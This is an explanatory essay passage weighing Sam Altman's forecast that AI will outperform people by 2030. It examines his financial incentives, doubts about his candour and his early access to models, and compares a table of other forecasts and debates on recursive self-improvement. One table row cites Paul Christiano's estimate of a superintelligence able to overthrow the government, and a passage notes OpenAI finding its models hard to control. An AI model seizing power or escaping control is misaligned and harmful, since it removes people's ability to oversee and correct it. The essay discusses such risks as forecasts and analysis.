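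He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". In the fuller translation in Huxiu, he is clearly talking about how slowly society and the economy adapt to a technology he still considered astonishing, though the quote alone sounds like a retreat from his forecasts about AI in general. He didn't say which of OpenAI's own forecasts he now thought wrong. His expectation in 2023 is known only from this later account, so nobody can work out how many years he was off by.

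The mistake still matters for another claim Altman made in the Berlin interview, that he could imagine AI doing 30 to 40% of the economy's tasks before long. That shift depends on the same customers and managers who were slow to change after GPT-4. The 2030 forecast doesn't depend on them, because a model can make a discovery before any company changes how it works.

Altman's biggest bet was on AI. When he and his co-founders started OpenAI in 2015, many researchers thought AGI was nearly impossible, and he told Senra that leading figures in the field criticised the company for pursuing it openly. They criticised it again when it staked its future on large language models. He was right about both to a degree few people expected.

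However, Altman explained the bet as an investor would. In his experience, the best investment may earn more than all the others combined, so a risky bet is fine if success would be valuable enough. An investor can sensibly back a project with a 10% chance of success if it might return a hundred times the money, but a forecaster who predicted that such projects would succeed would be wrong nine times out of ten. One great bet is therefore only modest evidence that the person who made it can reliably predict when things will happen.

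### What Altman stands to gain

In August 2025, a month before the Berlin interview, Altman said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI has to raise most of that money from others. A data centre takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so investors need to believe that models will keep improving and attracting customers until around the end of the decade. Altman's forecast gives them a reason to believe this. He told Senra that he spent most of his time on research and computing power, including how to finance what may become the most expensive infrastructure project in history.

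Some of his arguments could be correct and still help to sell data centres. In December 2026 he said that people badly underestimated how much computing power the world would want. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新预言摊牌* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he reasoned that a top mathematician with a million dollars' worth of processors might not know how to use them all on one problem, but 10,000 agents can split it up, with some looking for a proof and others for counterexamples. The argument is plausible because OpenAI had used about that many agents on Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI also needs people to accept it.

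A share offering gives Altman another reason to sound optimistic. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026, and in August its chief financial officer told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to The Next Web. Altman also promotes OpenAI's products. Two weeks after he admitted he had been too ambitious, he told Axios (2026) that with GPT-6 Astra it was as if anyone who wanted a company had "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". On 1 December he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). He was on stage with the head of Amazon Web Services at its re:Invent conference (Moore, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, 2026).

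Rivalry with Anthropic adds to the pressure. In April 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue chief had accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue projections. On Senra's podcast, Altman mocked people in the field who offer the public a cure for cancer in return for control over the future. He named nobody, but Business Insider and SiliconANGLE took him to mean Dario Amodei. The Next Web noted that Altman had made a similar promise the summer before, when he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out a cure. Amodei had just written that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their promises.

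This reduces how much a reader can learn from the forecast, but doesn't make it false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of an AI company would predict rapid progress 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of rapid progress before hearing the prediction should then raise that to only 54%. The same calculation applies to anyone who would say much the same thing either way, including Amodei and Musk.

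### Doubts about his candour

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In *Reflections*, Altman called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

The dispute returned in April 2026 with a New Yorker investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Altman's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and that the magazine's writers called these memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman has attributed the criticism to his tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the cognitive scientist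 Gary Marcus used the investigation to argue that Altman's decisions, such as whether to release a model that could help someone carry out a large cyberattack, may need outside review.

Sutskever and Amodei both left to found competing companies, and the allegations are mostly about how Altman dealt with colleagues. They provide little evidence of whether he believed his forecast for 2030. Anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed, however honest the forecaster. Altman's candour matters much more when he describes things that outsiders can't see, and his best claim to special knowledge is about those same things.

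### What he can see that others can't

Altman uses OpenAI's models months before the public does. On 2 September 2026 he asked Axios to "take our word for it" that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon (Allen 2026, *Axios interview*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day and, six days later, published the Navier–Stokes result, which came from an unreleased model. Altman must have known about Astra when he spoke, and quite possibly about the Navier–Stokes result too.

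So his forecast was right that time, but it covered only the next few days. Early access seems to help him much less with longer forecasts. If he didn't expect the Navier–Stokes result so soon, he can't have learned when it was coming from the models he had used before it. In December he said that after trying the newest internal model he no longer trusted his intuition about what models can do, according to 凤凰网. A forecast made in 2025 about 2030 depends mostly on trends that outsiders can also follow.

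Some of his statements also seem to go against OpenAI's commercial interest. In August 2025 he said that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5. He admitted his mistake about GPT-4 two months after OpenAI had filed for its share offering. Sanders reports that in the a16z podcast of December 2026 he called for limits on how intelligent models may become, so that people could still "make good predictions about the future". A company that sells intelligence has an obvious reason not to want such limits. If Altman would be much more likely to call for them after seeing models that worried him, the call is better evidence of rapid progress than any of his advertising.

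It isn't perfect evidence, though, because limits can help the company that proposes them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman wants AI labs to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a shared limit also slows the rivals and makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. Altman has considered this kind of advantage before. Willison quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he would like to release a free model soon, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Fortune reported that a jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

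OpenAI's actions are more convincing than Altman's statements. The company paused training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it could otherwise have sold. Both decisions cost it money, and neither bound its competitors. They suggest that OpenAI really finds its newest models powerful enough to be hard to control, though they are little evidence about 2030 in particular.

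### What other people predict

Quiroz-Gutierrez's June 2026 headline says that rival billionaires expect AI to surpass human intelligence "even sooner" than Altman does. In the updated article, only Amodei's forecast supports this, because Musk's remark is about money and has no date. Musk has elsewhere predicted AGI by the end of 2026, which would have supported the headline better.

That date appears in a table of forecasts in a 2026 forum post, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The post is also the source for the forecasts from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record; and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

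| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | Very surprised if not by 2030 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Shortly after 2027 |
| Musk | AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| Hassabis | AGI | About 50% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety | AGI | About 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
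| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year if nobody slows down |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
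| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The event Altman forecasts is the easiest in the table, so it should also have the highest probability. The AGI forecasts can't be compared exactly, since each forecaster may define AGI differently. If the probability in the Metaculus forecast rises at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 31% by 2030, close to Samotsvety's figure and well below Hassabis's. The roughly 2,000 Metaculus forecasters answered in February, before AI solved any of the most famous problems in mathematics, so their figures are probably out of date.

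The most cited survey is older still. In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. For machines being able to take over every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view, and that a question's wording can matter more than the respondents' expertise.

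The forecasts from November 2026 are much bolder. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who had recently joined OpenAI's board and spoke as a private citizen. His one-in-three forecast is the shortest of the group apart from Musk's. If the risk stayed the same each year, it would reach about 58% by the start of 2029, which fits Kokotajlo's "over 50%", though the two forecasts concern different events.

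In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Erdil is the most cautious of the four, but he too expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, Altman's forecast about robots will come true on time. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is also compatible with Altman's much narrower Berlin forecast.

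Patel's change of mind is useful evidence because he isn't raising money for a data centre. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He moved his forecast to 2030 after watching AI's progress in mathematics and reading what the companies had published about their own research. Anthropic, for example, reported that by August Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But much of the basis for his new forecast is figures that the companies chose to publish, so it is less independent of them than it looks.

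### Can present methods get to AGI?

Marcus has doubted for years that language models can lead to AGI. Newport quotes him as saying that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", and that the models inside agents would never be able to do what the companies had promised. His forecast about agents looks much weaker now, because the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year with models that are still basically language models.

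A narrower version of Marcus's argument has held up better. He has long said that language models need to be combined with software that follows explicit rules, and several of the successes of 2026 combined the two. Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Zeng and colleagues had their model write the rules of each game as a program before it planned a move. A sceptic can take this as a sign that language models aren't enough on their own. But the models wrote the proofs and the programs, and the conventional software only checked or ran them, so it would be odd to give the software most of the credit.

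The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more specific doubt in the autumn of 2026, after AI had begun to solve major problems. As Patel quotes him, Ord sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". People had posed the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes and the question of how fast one can multiply matrices, so the models only had to find answers. If Ord is right, AI could go on solving problems faster than any human while people still decided which were worth solving. That would satisfy Altman's Berlin forecast, but a system that relied on people to choose its problems would have trouble meeting the charter's requirement of high autonomy.

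Patel accepts the observation but draws the opposite conclusion. AI solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics without this ability, so he thinks it may be able to improve AI without it too. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, but an AI company is happy with any change that makes training cheaper or the model better. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a lot in that kind of work. Patel cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, two years earlier because much of what it needed was already known.

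Patel also concedes a good deal to the sceptics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, because it lacks basic learning abilities. His forecast therefore depends on models first automating AI research, and on their successors then acquiring the abilities today's models lack. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) recalls a September guest post in which Ramez Naam argued that no such explosion is imminent.

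Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research is more like proving theorems or office work. A proof checker can verify a proof without any new experiment, but a new training method may have to run for weeks on thousands of processors before anyone knows whether it works, and a million extra AI researchers would have to share those processors. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace covers only well-scoped tasks, so it is weak evidence about the part of research that involves deciding what to try.
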